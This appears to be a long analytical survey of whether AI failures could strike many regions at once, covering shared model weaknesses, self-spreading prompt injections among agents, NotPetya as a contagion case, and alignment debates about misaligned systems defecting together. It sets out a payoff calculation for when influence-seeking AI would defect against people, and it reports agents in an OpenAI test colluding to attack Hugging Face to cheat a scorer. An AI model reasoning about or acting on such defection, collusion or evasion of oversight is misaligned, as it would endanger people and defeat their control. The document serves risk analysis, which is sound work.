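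In *Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness* (2026), Elmecker-Plakolm, Szpruch and colleagues found that groups of models shared more weaknesses after training on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1, and still more after further training on those of Claude Opus 4.6. Because the study compares the same models before and after this training, it is better evidence of a cause than the leaderboard studies, which can only observe that related models make similar errors. The result also means that a weakness can persist after the developer of the original model fixes it, because models trained on the original's outputs keep the weakness until their own developers find it.

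Checking the training data may not be enough to prevent this. Cloud and colleagues (2025) use the term *subliminal learning* for a process in which one model passes a trait to another through data that shows no visible sign of the trait. It happens mainly when both models started from the same base, so a region that trained its own base model from scratch should be much less exposed than one that adapted somebody else's. But a developer that adapts a popular base model and then trains it on outputs from another model built on the same base could pick up that model's traits this way.

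A model developed in one country can be built on a model from another. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, trained versions of Meta's Llama, an American model, on the outputs of its own R1. Tieman and Markou's sample includes one of these versions. It could be labeled Chinese for its developer or American for its base model, but neither label would show which defects it might have inherited.

### American and Chinese models

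For much of the world, the practical alternative to an American model is a Chinese one. None of the published figures compares the two groups directly:

| Study | Models | American and Chinese models |
|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues, Hugging Face | 349 | Both in the sample, no separate figures |
| Kim and colleagues, HELM | 71 | Both in the sample, no separate figures |
| Kim and colleagues, hiring | 20 | No Chinese models |
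| Tieman and Markou | 38 | Both in the sample, no separate figures |
| Ross and colleagues | 7 | American only |
| Spiro | 3 | American only |
| Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues | Several small groups | Both in the groups, no separate figures |

The leaderboard results still give a partial answer. On Hugging Face, every pair of models agreed on wrong answers more often than chance, including every pair of one American and one Chinese model. HELM has 46 models from American developers and 12 from Chinese ones, or 552 such mixed pairs. About 62 of all HELM pairs (2.5%) did not agree on wrong answers more often than chance. Even if all 62 were mixed pairs, about 490 of the 552 (89%) would still have done so.

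Adding a model from the other country therefore does not make errors independent. It would be more useful to know whether the errors of a mixed pair are less alike than those of two American models of the same accuracy. Kim and colleagues have published their data and code, so somebody could work this out without testing any new models.

The answer would still be limited because the models in those samples are from 2024 or earlier. Developers have since copied more from one another, which would tend to make models more alike. The questions also came from an English-language exam. Models that agree on it might still answer differently in Chinese, or on politically sensitive subjects where the two countries' laws differ.

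### From wrong answers to dangerous failures

Shared wrong answers on leaderboards are only weak evidence that models would also share a catastrophic failure. Every model on a leaderboard gets the same questions, which resembles a worldwide trigger, whereas models deployed in different regions may face different inputs.

Most leaderboard errors are failures of knowledge or reasoning, but a model can know the right answer and still do harm because it obeys a malicious instruction or because someone has switched off its filter. Kim and colleagues' figures don't measure such failures. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues' figures are more relevant because they concern resistance to attack, but a model's failure in a laboratory does not show that it would cause a disaster in two regions at once.

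Some of the agreement may come from mistakes in the answer key. If the key is wrong, two accurate models will both give the right answer and be marked as making the same error. The more accurate the models, the larger the share of their recorded errors that comes from bad keys. This could explain part of the link between accuracy and similarity, but it is unlikely to explain why ordinary models agree at three times the chance rate.

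Rare failures may also follow a different pattern from common ones. Pairwise agreement on everyday mistakes doesn't determine the chance that five models all fail at once, as the example of five regions showed. The risk could be lower than estimates from leaderboard data if dangerous failures mostly come from quirks of one company's training. It could also be higher, because attackers look for methods that work on many models, and nobody chose the leaderboard questions to make many models fail.

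To support the inference, researchers would have to test for dangerous failures directly. They would give models from different companies and countries the same realistic tasks, such as approving drug doses or controlling a simulated power grid, in each region's languages and with its filters on. They would record which cases each model failed, not just how many. Then they could check whether pairs of models that give the same wrong answers on leaderboards also share these failures, much as Tieman and Markou used ordinary writing to predict errors on unrelated tests. They would need to compare models of equal ability and know which models were built from others.

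Dangerous failures are rare, so testing whether models fail together can take many trials. Suppose two models each fail once in 1,000 trials. They would fail together once in a million trials if their failures were independent, and once in 10,000 if a tenth of their failures were shared. Telling these cases apart by running both models on every trial would take about 30,000 trials. That should produce about three joint failures if a tenth are shared, and almost certainly none if the failures are independent.

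A developer that has already found 30 dangerous failures in its own model can check for shared failures with fewer tests by running only those 30 cases on another company's model. If a tenth of failures are shared, the second model will fail about three of the cases. If failures are independent, it will almost certainly pass them all. Companies have good reason not to publish such cases, since attackers could use them. But an American company can make the comparison without sending its list to China, because it can download the weights of many Chinese models and run the tests on its own machines.

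## Can a failure spread from one region to the others?

Two regions whose models share no faults can still fail together, because one can pass its failure to the other, even without an attack. In *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025) imagine a manufacturer whose forecasting agent misreads "10.5K units" on a chart as "105K". A purchasing agent then orders materials for 105,000 units, a planning agent rearranges the factory, and a logistics agent books trucks and warehouses. Only the first agent made a mistake, but if the agents serve sites in different regions, the error crosses borders before anyone notices. Reid and colleagues list such cascades separately from monoculture failures.

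A failure that spreads starts in one place and reaches others after delays that depend on their connections to the origin, so it leaves a different record from failures with a common cause. It can also die out if each failed system passes it to too few others. A faulty update that a provider sends straight to every customer can't die out this way, because it doesn't depend on one system passing it to another.

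### The reproduction number

Whether a failure dies out depends on its *reproduction number*, R, which epidemiologists use for pathogens. It is the average number of other systems to which one infected system passes the failure:

R = contacts per day × chance of transmission per contact × days until repair.

Suppose each infected system contacts 20 others a day, passes on the failure in 10% of those contacts, and stays infected for one day. R is 20 × 0.1 × 1 = 2, so the number of new cases doubles daily. If engineers repaired each system in 0.4 days, R would be 0.8. One infected system would then lead to 1 + 0.8 + 0.8² + … = 5 cases on average, including itself, and the outbreak would end.

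The threshold for sustained spread is R = 1, where R is the average number of other systems that each failed system causes to fail. Even when R is 2, about one outbreak in five that starts from a single system dies out by chance. A few systems with very many connections can also sustain an outbreak that would otherwise end. *Opinion Dynamics* (2025), a survey of mathematical models of spread, reports that the threshold vanishes in some networks with such highly connected systems, so even a failure with a tiny chance of transmission can persist.

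### Two regions with few links

Suppose two regions have 10 million systems each, R is 2, and repaired systems are immune. The failure starts in one system in the first region, and one transmission in 1,000 crosses to the second. By day 9 there have been 2 + 4 + … + 512 = 1,022 transmissions, so about one has crossed. If fewer links connect the regions, so that only one transmission in 10,000 crosses, the first crossing comes on about day 12 or 13. With one in 100,000, it comes on about day 16. Each tenfold cut delays the first crossing by little more than three days, because daily transmissions double each day and so grow tenfold in that time.

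The outbreak eventually infects about 80% of the first region, which takes nearly eight million transmissions. The second region would have an even chance of escaping only if about one transmission in nine million crossed into it.

Faster repair would protect the second region better. If R is 0.8 there and one transmission in 1,000 still crosses the border, about 8,000 failures arrive. Each leads to five cases on average, for a total of 40,000, or 0.4% of the region's systems.

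The repairs have to remove the flaw, though. *An Epidemic Threshold Set for Networks* (2026) simulated outbreaks in which members of a network could catch an infection again after recovering. The infection broke out across the whole network even when it was above the epidemic threshold in only some communities, presumably because those communities kept reinfecting the rest.

### NotPetya and the server in Ghana

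On 27 June 2017, the NotPetya malware began wiping computers in Ukraine. A case study by Columbia SIPA (2022) says its makers had combined two existing hacking tools, one of them stolen from the US National Security Agency. They delivered it through updates to M.E.Doc, an accounting program that Ukraine in effect required of companies doing business there. Andrew Powell, who later became head of information security at the Danish shipping company Maersk, believed it damaged about 600 companies worldwide. In Dark Reading's *Maersk CISO Says NotPeyta Devastated Several Unnamed US firms*, he said that any company filing a Ukrainian tax return was hit. The American companies Merck and FedEx each lost more than $300 million.

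M.E.Doc was a shared cause of the first infections, but NotPetya then spread through each company's own network, which often crossed borders. At the shipping company Maersk, it started with one user in Odessa. According to Powell, it did most of the damage within seven minutes. It destroyed 49,000 laptops and disabled more than 1,000 applications. If it grew from one machine to 49,000 in those seven minutes, it doubled about every 27 seconds. At that rate, a tenfold cut in the links between two offices would have delayed its spread from one to the other by about 90 seconds.

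BTW Media's *The day global shipping lost its digital memory* recounts that Maersk kept control of its ships, but booking and port gates failed. For days the company could not tell what was in its millions of containers or where they should go.

After the NotPetya cyberattack, technicians found backups, three to seven days old, of almost all Maersk's servers. But TimeMachineGo's *Sobering account of the NotPetya cyberattack* (2018), quoting Wired, reports that they had none for the domain controllers, the servers that determine who may use which system. About 150 of these copied their data to one another so that any of them could replace the others, but NotPetya wiped them together. After calling around the world, administrators found one intact controller in Ghana, where a blackout had disconnected it before the attack (Bekker, 2018).

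The connection from Ghana was so slow that sending the data to England would have taken days. Nobody in the office had a British visa, so one employee flew to Nigeria and handed the hard drive to a colleague, who took it to Heathrow. Andy Greenberg reported these details for Wired, and Boing Boing's *The true story of Notpetya* (2018) quotes his account. Powell said the surviving server was in Lagos and was flown to Copenhagen. He joined Maersk a year after the attack, and the handover in Nigeria may explain the difference. BTW Media cautions that the Ghana account is journalism, not an official forensic report. In both versions, a power cut saved the server.

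Recovering the directory took nine days. Maersk's chair later said the company had reinstalled 4,000 servers and 45,000 computers in ten days. Maersk estimated its losses at $250–300 million.

The power cut left Maersk with a copy that the network could not reach, which the company had not planned for. The 150 controllers were good protection against a fire or a broken disk, but the connections that kept them up to date also exposed them all to the same attack. Maersk could not have counted on a blackout. If each controller was offline 0.1% of the time, independently of the others, the chance that at least one was offline at a given moment was 1 − 0.999¹⁵⁰, or about 14%. Deliberately keeping a copy offline would have raised that chance to nearly 100%. Powell's main advice afterwards was to invest in offline backups.

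Maersk also relied on systems that NotPetya had not damaged. Airlines carried the drive, and employees coordinated through WhatsApp on their own phones. If a region's flights and telephones had failed too, it might have had no quick way to fetch an intact copy from abroad.

### Instructions that copy themselves between AI agents

Researchers have tested whether harmful instructions can spread among AI agents in a similar way, with each agent that accepts them passing them on. In the largest simulation, Gu, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Agent Smith*, had up to one million agents chat in random pairs. In each round half the agents asked questions, and only they could infect their partners. If a chat transmits the infection with probability β and an infected agent recovers in each round with probability γ, then

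R = ½ × β × 1/γ.

Gu and colleagues derive that R exceeds 1 when β is more than 2γ. In a run that started with 1,024 infected agents, the infection reached nearly all of the million agents in 27 to 31 rounds. Their formula implies that starting from one infected agent would have added about 14 rounds, and that infecting a billion agents instead of a million would also add only about 14.

When agents are paired at random, borders don't affect the spread, because an agent in Peru is as likely to meet one in Norway as one next door. *Prompt Infection* (Lee and Tiwari, 2024) also assumed random pairing, with 10 to 50 agents, and the infectious instructions reached all of them in about 5 to 11 turns. In a variant where the agents' memory systems gave the instructions no special importance, agents had the same contacts, but the number infected soon fell to zero because the infection did not last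 long enough in each agent.

A later study, *AgentWorm* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026), used isolated networks to test agents on OpenClaw, a program that people use to run AI agents on their own computers. The harmful instructions took hold and were ready to spread again in 40% to 84% of trials, depending on the model. Zhang and colleagues assumed each agent has five contacts per cycle of interaction, so each infected agent would cause 2.0 to 4.2 new infections per cycle. They projected that an outbreak among 40,000 agents using the most compliant model would approach its peak within seven or eight cycles. Even if operators cleaned half the infected agents every cycle, 37% to 58% of agents would stay infected.

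The projection depends heavily on the assumption of five contacts per cycle. With one contact per cycle and the same cleaning, an infected agent lasts two cycles on average, so R is 1 × 0.4 × 2 = 0.8 for the most resistant model, and the outbreak dies out. For the most compliant model, R is about 1.7, and the outbreak continues.

Data from Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, don't establish how many contacts are realistic. *Exploring Agent Interactions in MoltBook through Social Network Analysis* (2026) found about 4.2 connections per agent and an average of 3.4 steps between any two. But the sample apparently contained only a few hundred agents, and connected agents don't necessarily make contact in every cycle. *Large-Scale Analysis of Persuasive Content on Moltbook* (2026) summarises work by Williams and Ferdinand, which found that almost all active agents became connected within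 a day but mostly broadcast messages without engaging with one another. A harmful post could therefore reach many agents on Moltbook but persuade few of them.

The most recent tests are less alarming than the simulations of 2024. Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) point out in *Mind Viruses* that if an infected agent transmits with probability p, it must meet more than 1/p others for the infection to grow. In their chains of agents, p was about 55% for the usual type of infected agent, so two contacts would be enough. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was immune and Gemini 3.1 Pro nearly so, but GPT-5.4 was about as susceptible as the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. A short warning in an agent's standing instructions gave almost complete protection.

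Distance also weakened the spread. In teams of six agents, instructions that spread well when the first infected agent could message everyone usually failed when they had to pass through an intermediary. Papadopoulos and colleagues later developed instructions that survived ten steps, but agents often reworded them, so the original harmful idea faded as the instructions kept spreading. In a local imitation of Moltbook, where agents read public posts instead of private messages, instructions alone failed to spread. On the real Moltbook, the researchers found several attempts to spread instructions but no evidence that any had been very successful.

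These results suggest that such outbreaks are possible but currently hard to sustain. They are weaker evidence about what a determined attacker could do, because the researchers tuned their instructions mainly to two models. Papadopoulos and colleagues warn that once many agents are infected, operators may have to reset most of them at once to stop the infection from returning. If so, a region that has cleaned its own agents could be infected again by a neighbour that hasn't.

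### Barriers between regions

Separate platforms reduce contact between regions, but they help less if they share a code library. Zhang and colleagues found that harmful instructions succeeded in 82% of trials when they spread through shared add-ons, compared with 51% and 55% for the other two routes tested. Instructions in add-ons also travelled further, an average of 4.8 out of five possible steps, compared with 3.0 when agents had to write them out themselves. Copying a file preserves the instructions, whereas agents tend to reword them. If every region downloads the same harmful add-on directly, the library is a common cause of failure and the links between regions no longer matter.

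Shared messaging services have a similar effect. OpenClaw works with more than 50 messaging platforms, so two agents may be able to reach each other with a single message even if they run on different companies' computers in different regions.

Disconnecting a network can reduce contacts to zero, as in Ghana, but a region has to do it before the failure arrives. Disconnecting after seven minutes would have been too late for most of Maersk. Disconnection also cuts off trade and help from abroad, so governments will hesitate to order it based on an early rumour. It is hardest to maintain where AI agents act across jurisdictions, because their work requires cross-border connections. Maersk was exposed because it did business in Ukraine, and an AI agent that filed a company's taxes in thirty countries would have contacts in all thirty.

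Running different software in each region lowers the chance that a contact transmits the failure. This works well against a program that exploits one flaw in Windows, but less well against an attacker that can adapt. In an isolated test, *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (2026) found that malicious software directed by an AI model could spread across a network of dissimilar machines. Using different AI models does not guarantee containment either. *Contagion Networks* (2026) measured how preferences for problem-solving strategies passed between GPT-4o, DeepSeek and Claude. Its equivalent of R was about 1.3, above the threshold of 1, but this came from only four runs and the study measured the spread of preferences, not harmful instructions.

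### Testing for spread with onset times

Investigators who know when each region failed can test whether the failure spread. They rank the later regions by how closely each was connected to the first one that failed, then compare that ranking with the order in which they failed. With five regions, the four later failures can occur in 24 orders. If a common cause made those regions fail in random order, the two rankings would have a one in 24 chance, or about 4%, of matching exactly. With seven regions, the chance is one in 720.

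The ranking must come from records made before the incident, because otherwise investigators may choose whichever measure of connection fits. The times must also be precise enough to show the order of the failures. If Maersk's offices had reported their failures to the nearest hour, they would all have seemed to fail at the same time.

Some common causes also make regions fail one after another. A staged update reaches regions in the order the provider chose, which may resemble the order in which they are connected, so investigators should compare the time each region began to fail with the release log. A defect triggered by a calendar date appears in each region at local midnight, so the failures move from east to west regardless of how the regions are connected.

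Testing at only one level can also mislead. Investigators who compared when infections began at the 600 companies that NotPetya damaged might infer a common cause, since many of them received it through M.E.Doc. Investigators who compared when infections began on computers within Maersk would infer spread. Both conclusions would be correct, but a government that looked only at the comparison between companies might secure software updates and leave the company networks unchanged.

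The hardest part of showing that a failure spread between regions is that connected systems tend to be alike. Two regions that trade heavily may use the same model and receive the same new kind of input within days of each other, so one fails soon after the other even though neither caused the other's failure. Onset times alone therefore can't distinguish contagion from similarity. *Let There Be Claws* (2026), a study of Moltbook, cites earlier work on human social networks whose title states that the two are "generically confounded" in observational data.

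To tell whether a failure spread or came from a shared defect, it would help to compare closely linked regions that run different models with regions that run the same model but have few links. If the failure moves quickly through the first group and doesn't reach the second, it probably spread. If it affects only the second group, a shared defect is more likely. Message logs are better evidence, because they can show whether a region received anything harmful from another before it failed.

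## Would misaligned AI systems act against people everywhere at once?

Misaligned AI systems could make every region fail if copies in different countries all had the same reason to stop cooperating at the same moment. This would not require links between regions or a company sending out a faulty update. In *What failure looks like* (2019), Paul Christiano, who works on AI alignment (making AI systems pursue the aims people intend), describes how such a reason might arise.

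### When cooperation stops paying

Christiano worries about *influence-seeking* systems, which try to gain and keep control over things like money, institutions or armies. Developers train an AI system by repeatedly adjusting it towards whatever scores well. An influence-seeking system would try to score well because developers deploy systems that do. A system that only aimed to do its job would also score well, so developers can't tell from the scores which kind they have. Christiano doesn't know how often training would produce influence-seekers. Many different goals would give a system a reason to seek influence, which makes influence-seekers more likely. But training changes a system gradually, so it may already be aiming at roughly the right thing by the time it could plan far enough ahead to seek influence.

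An influence-seeking system does best by being useful as long as people can shut it down. Christiano still expects occasional bad failures, such as an automated company running off with the money, but society would recover from those. Eventually, though, so much might depend on AI that society could not recover if many automated systems failed together. Influence-seeking systems would then gain more from controlling what was left after a catastrophe than from continuing to cooperate.

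Whether a misaligned system gains by defecting can depend on whether systems in other regions defect too. Suppose a system values continued cooperation at 1, a successful defection, from which people can't recover, at 5, and a failed one, after which people shut it down, at 0. Defecting is then better than cooperating if its chance of success is above one in five. Suppose also that the chance is 2% if the systems in one region defect alone, and 60% if those in all five regions do. Defecting alone is worth 0.02 × 5 = 0.1, and defecting together is worth 0.6 × 5 = 3. The systems in any one region would therefore lose by defecting alone, but would gain by defecting if they expected those in the other four to do so too.

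A crisis could break this deadlock. If a war raised one region's chance of success to 25%, defecting alone would be worth 1.25, more than cooperation. Christiano likewise expects an unrecoverable catastrophe to begin during a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack. In his scenario, a few automated systems go wrong after a local shock, and the disruption moves other systems further from their training conditions, so more of them fail. Frightened people then make mistakes too. This failure would spread from one region to the next, but it would get far only because systems elsewhere were already brittle or influence-seeking.

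Based on the same numbers, a region that can recover also seems to protect the others. If that region could help restore human control elsewhere, defection would be less likely to succeed anywhere, and influence-seeking systems would have more reason to keep cooperating.

One reader of the essay objected that the systems with the most influence also have the most to lose in a catastrophe, so they would have an incentive to police the rest. In the example, a system with enough influence to value cooperation at 4 would defect only if its chance of success were above 80%. A system whose developer was about to replace it would have less reason to hold back, since it would lose its influence anyway. In the same discussion, Christiano said his median expectation was that people would solve the alignment problem well enough to avoid catastrophe.

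### Copies with the same aims

The deadlock is easier to break if the systems in every region are copies of one another. Evan Hubinger, another alignment researcher, expects advanced AI systems to be so alike that either nearly all will be misaligned or nearly none will. Training the first very capable system will cost far more than running it, so its developer will be able to run many copies. Most organisations will find it cheaper to license a copy than to train their own system. A government that doesn't want to depend on a foreign system will probably imitate the method that worked, because a failed training run is expensive. Developers will also use the first system to help build its successors, which may then have similar aims. Hubinger expects the leading systems to be far ahead by the time smaller and more reckless developers can build an equivalent of the first one.

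If Hubinger is right, a region gains little independence by building its own model, and people could not use aligned systems in one region to counter misaligned systems in another. He also expects misaligned systems to coordinate easily because they would be similar. They could all wait until a joint defection was likely to succeed, so the first defection anyone noticed might be impossible to recover from.

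Misalignment of this kind would be a latent defect with an unusual trigger, the system's own judgement that the time has come to act. Copies that followed the same news might reach that judgement on the same day without communicating. A war in one region could then trigger copies worldwide if they all read about it.

Rohin Shah, also an alignment researcher, replied that he expected systems to share algorithms but to differ in the data that developers use for *fine-tuning*, the further training that adapts a model to a particular task. He thought alignment would depend significantly on that data. Hubinger answered that a system general enough to do every task needs fine-tuning only to show it which task to do, and he did not expect this to change its underlying aims.

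Some later evidence supports Shah. Dung and Mai describe experiments in which researchers fine-tuned language models to write insecure code, and the models then behaved badly in many other areas too. Fine-tuning on a narrow task can therefore change a model's behavior well beyond that task. But these experiments made models worse, and they don't show that a region's ordinary fine-tuning would correct a misaligned aim that its base model already had.

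How much regional fine-tuning protects people depends on whether it works independently in each region. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the base model used in five regions is misaligned:

| Effect of fine-tuning | Chance that all five regions have misaligned systems |
|---|---|
| It never corrects the fault | 10% |
| It has a one in three chance of correcting the fault, in all regions or none | 6.7% |
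| It has a one in three chance of correcting the fault, independently in each region | 1.3% |

Even unreliable fine-tuning would help a lot if it failed for different reasons in different places, but much less if every region used the same method.

Another participant supported Hubinger with the history of fighter planes. Almost all of them were biplanes in the First World War, and in the Second they were metal monoplanes, whichever country built them. Competitors tend to converge on similar designs. However, someone else pointed out that the Manhattan Project developed two quite different atomic bombs at once, and both worked. The planes also illustrate Shah's point, because planes of similar design fought on opposite sides.

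Shah doubted that similarity would make coordination easy. People are very similar and still fail to cooperate. Even identical systems can come into conflict if each cares about its own position.

### Whether there would be a warning

Shah also argued that Hubinger's prediction of no warning requires AI systems as a group to jump suddenly from barely being able to deceive anyone to carrying out a successful joint defection. If abilities grow gradually, some systems should try to deceive people before they are good at it, and people should catch them. Others whose developers were about to replace them might attempt a plan even if it was unlikely to work.

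Hubinger replied that a system has less reason to gamble if its replacement will probably have similar aims. He also expected developers to find clumsy deception during training and not release the model. He and Shah disagreed partly about the meaning of "warning", which Shah applied to such a discovery and Hubinger applied only to obvious harm from a deployed system.

Gradual progress in AI might still give no warning, just as a ship's captain may notice nothing before a mutiny. The sailors keep quiet until enough of them have joined. This requires only that they learn to hide their plans and judge their chances before they are strong enough to succeed. Shah accepted that this argument applies to attempts to take over the world, but he still expected lesser deceptions first, as happens among humans.

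His estimates assume that abilities grow gradually and that nobody has solved the problem by the time AI systems can do the harm in question. He gave a 95% chance of a minor incident that does some actual damage, 60% for a major one that would be huge news, and 20% for a failed attempt to take over the world. On these figures, governments would probably get a serious warning but could not count on seeing a takeover attempt fail first.

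Christiano adds that governments may not accept expensive precautions without a clear warning, and that if developers are good at stopping small failures, there may never be a medium-sized failure to provide that warning.

### A patchwork of states

In the discussion of Christiano's essay, Carl Shulman described an outcome in which some states fall to their AI systems, others don't, and both kinds continue to exist. In his example, AI systems take over the United States and China, including their robot armies, while Japan's AI assistants and robot army remain under human control.

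Shulman could imagine an intermediate outcome but thought it would be unstable, so he expected one extreme or the other. People with fairly well aligned systems would use them to build better aligned ones and undo much of the damage, while people who had lost the power to do that would go on to lose nearly all control over the future.

The patchwork requires Japan's systems to have different aims from the American and Chinese ones, which Hubinger considers unlikely, or at least to stay loyal until Japanese engineers can fix them. Japan would also need enough power to resist its neighbours. A slow takeover abroad would help by giving Japan time to inspect its own systems and disconnect any closely related to those that had rebelled.

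Takeovers need not be violent or obvious. Christiano imagines military leaders who issue an order and find that their automated forces ignore it. Any attempt to respond may run into the same problem. If this happened quietly in one country, its neighbours might not notice, and so would learn nothing about their own systems.

### Safety methods with the same weaknesses

A region with its own model may still depend on the same safety methods as everyone else. Dung and Mai compared seven such methods against seven conditions under which a method might fail. The three methods that are easiest to adopt share five of those conditions. The first is *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, in which people rate a model's answers and training pushes the model towards the answers they prefer. The second is a variant that replaces some or all of the human ratings with ratings from an AI model. The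 third, *weak-to-strong generalisation*, trains a strong model under a weaker supervisor.

All three methods may fail if a model learns early in training to pretend to be aligned. It would give answers that earn good ratings, but behave differently once people could no longer correct it. They may also fail if AI abilities grow very quickly or reach extreme levels, or if judging an answer is nearly as hard as producing one.

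Methods that take more resources have different weaknesses. In *debate*, two AI systems argue before a human judge, which may expose a system that is pretending to be aligned. But debate fails if the two systems collude. *Representation engineering* changes the patterns inside a model that correspond to traits such as honesty. It isn't vulnerable to collusion, but a model that learned to deceive early enough might be able to evade it.

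Dung and Mai compared methods rather than developers or countries, but they describe human feedback as a default part of many developers' training. Two unrelated models could therefore easily keep a misaligned aim for the same reason, and several regions would then have misaligned systems. Those systems would not necessarily have the same aims, and Shah asked Hubinger why anyone should expect them to. Systems with different misaligned aims might compete with one another as well as with people, and they would have less reason to act at the same time.

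The comparison is also exploratory. It relies mostly on reasoning about each method and doesn't estimate how often two of them would fail together. It gives good reason to doubt that companies' safety efforts are independent, but it can't provide a correlation to use in the regional formulas.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI ran tens of thousands of AI agents on a test of hacking ability. The company meant to keep them isolated from one another, but about 1,200 made contact, and about 700 of those joined an attack on Hugging Face. These counts come from *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), which METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, carried out with a researcher from Redwood Research.

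The ratio of 700 to 1,200, or 58%, may understate how often agents agreed when invited, because some of the others may have finished before the attack began. By the afternoon of 11 July, the vast majority of the agents then in contact were taking part. Dividing 700 by the total number of agents would give at most 3.5%, but this would be misleading because most agents never made contact and so never faced the choice. METR found an agent that recognised the activity as malicious and declined to join, so participation was not automatic.

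In a summary under the same title, Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, says the main model involved was an internal OpenAI model and attributes roughly 5% of the activity to another, GPT-5.6 Sol. Most of the activity therefore came from copies of a single model. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) reports that the agents organised themselves into a sprawling hierarchy. Ajeya Cotra, another investigator, found that many were willing to risk failing their own tasks to help the group. This counts against Shah's suggestion that similar systems would struggle to cooperate, although this was an easy case for cooperation because the agents had much the same goal of finding a way to cheat on the test.

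The attack is poor evidence that copies would turn against people simultaneously. The first agents made contact on 8 July, others joined over the next few days, and the attack began on 11 July. The attack grew through communication, like a spreading failure. The agents also worked in one company's test, so the incident can't show how copies in different regions would behave if they couldn't communicate.

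The Hugging Face attack was the kind of early failure that Shah expected. *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (Cotra, 2026) calls it a major warning shot that may be the last. Cotra's reasoning is close to Hubinger's. These agents were trying to fool an automated scorer and made little effort to hide from people, but she thinks later ones could cover their tracks better. She expects that within six months, leading AI agents will probably be able to set up a hidden, lasting operation inside an AI company. This is a personal forecast that the investigation did not test.

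The test conditions limit what else one can infer. OpenAI had instructed the agents to hack, although not to attack Hugging Face, and the ones that began looking for ways to cheat had usually received an impossible task by mistake. In the LessWrong forum's discussion of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning*, one reader cited METR's estimate that 30–40% of the target programs were impossible to exploit in the intended way, and argued that the test itself was a significant cause of the incident. The investigators also concentrated on a single week and could not run the main model, so they couldn't check how it would behave on ordinary work.

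The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR had documented dozens more incidents across all the major AI companies, not just OpenAI. A quirk of one company's training is therefore unlikely to explain them all. But if two companies' models misbehave in tests designed by the same evaluator, the evaluator's mistake may be the common cause. Misbehavior in tests that different people designed without copying one another's tasks would be stronger evidence of a shared disposition.

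### Independent acts from a shared disposition

Copies of a model can have the same disposition and still act independently. Suppose that in every region a model does something its operators have forbidden in 8% of its runs, and that no run influences another. The chance of at least one such act in 100 runs is

1 − 0.92¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.9998.

With 100 runs in each of five regions, the chance that every region has at least one forbidden act is still about 99.9%. But if operators started a single run in each region at the same moment, the chance that all five would include a forbidden act is 0.08⁵, or about three in a million. A shared disposition therefore makes such acts nearly certain in every region, but not likely to happen at the same time.

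The first clear case of misalignment in one region would still be strong evidence about the system's copies in all the others, as with any flaw in a shared release.

Most forbidden acts would do little harm. Suppose one in 10,000 disables a region's essential functions, and each region has a million runs a year. At 0.08 forbidden acts per run, each region has an average of 1,000,000 × 0.08 / 10,000 = 8 such failures a year. If each failure lasts a day, all five regions are down together on about one day in 200 million. If each lasts 30 days, all five are down together about 2.6% of the time, or nine to ten days a year, without any coordination between the copies.

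Independent acts would give some warning. In this example, the first region fails after about nine days on average, and the second follows about 11 days later. The gap might give the other regions enough time to switch off their copies, if someone recognised the cause. There would be no gap if the copies coordinated or waited for the same signal.

These figures are illustrations, not a forecast. Evaluators often choose tasks that are likely to elicit misbehavior, so a rate of 8% in a test would be weak evidence of the rate in a hospital. Nobody knows what share of forbidden acts would be catastrophic. A developer would probably withdraw a model long before it had disabled a region eight times. Runs are also not fully independent, because many users give a model similar tasks.

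Test results could also understate the risk. An influence-seeking system of the kind Christiano describes would behave well in tests as long as cooperating helped it gain influence, so its measured rate of forbidden acts might be zero until it defected.

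## Which catastrophic failures would leave some regions able to recover?

A misaligned AI system that hid its aims until it could win would be unusually hard to recover from, because it might then attack the regions it had missed. Most catastrophes would not do this. For example, a faulty update does not affect a hospital that never installed it, and a virus reaches an island only if somebody carries it there. Two classification schemes from research on global risks help predict which failures would leave some region able to recover.

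### How a catastrophe starts, grows and reaches everyone

*Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction* (Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg, 2020) divides the path to extinction into three stages: a process starts to do serious damage, the damage grows to a global scale, and it reaches everyone. People can prevent the initial catastrophe, respond before it becomes global, or be resilient enough that some survive and rebuild.

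Human-made catastrophes differ in how many people it takes to cause them and in what those people know and intend. A small group may cause one without realising that its activity is dangerous, may know the danger but intend no harm, or may cause it deliberately. If millions of people cause the damage together, as with climate change, no single company or laboratory can prevent it.

The classes for the two later stages say more about regions:

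| Stage | Class | How it works | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth to global scale | Large | The damage is global before anyone can respond | Asteroid impact |
| Growth to global scale | Leverage | One or a few steps multiply the damage enormously | An order to launch nuclear weapons |
| Growth to global scale | Cascading | Many smaller steps add up | Epidemic |
| Reaching everyone | Ubiquity | The danger is everywhere people could live | A toxin throughout the atmosphere |
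| Reaching everyone | Vector | People carry the danger with them | A pandemic with a long incubation period |
| Reaching everyone | Agency | Someone or something tries to reach everybody | An AI system that kills people so that they can't interfere |
| Reaching everyone | Habitat | The environment can no longer support people | Years too dark for crops |
| Reaching everyone | Capability | Society loses an ability it can't regain | Permanent collapse of civilisation |

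In these terms, a faulty update that a provider sends to every customer at once is a leverage risk, while a computer worm is a cascading risk.

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues calculate the chance of extinction as

p = c × g × e,

where c is the chance of a catastrophe, g is the chance that it becomes global if it happens, and e is the chance that a global catastrophe kills everyone. The formula also works for regional recovery if e is instead the chance that a global catastrophe leaves no region able to recover. This version of e is at least as high as the original, because millions of people could survive without any region restoring its power or hospitals.

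Suppose c is 10%, g is 20% and e is 5%, so p is 0.1%. Halving any one of them halves p, so Cotton-Barratt and colleagues advise asking which of the three a given budget could halve the most times. A probability near 100% is usually hard to halve. For example, once a large asteroid hits the Earth, the damage will almost certainly be global, so money does more good when spent on deflecting asteroids and securing food supplies. Similarly, a fault that reaches every region within minutes leaves nobody time to contain it.

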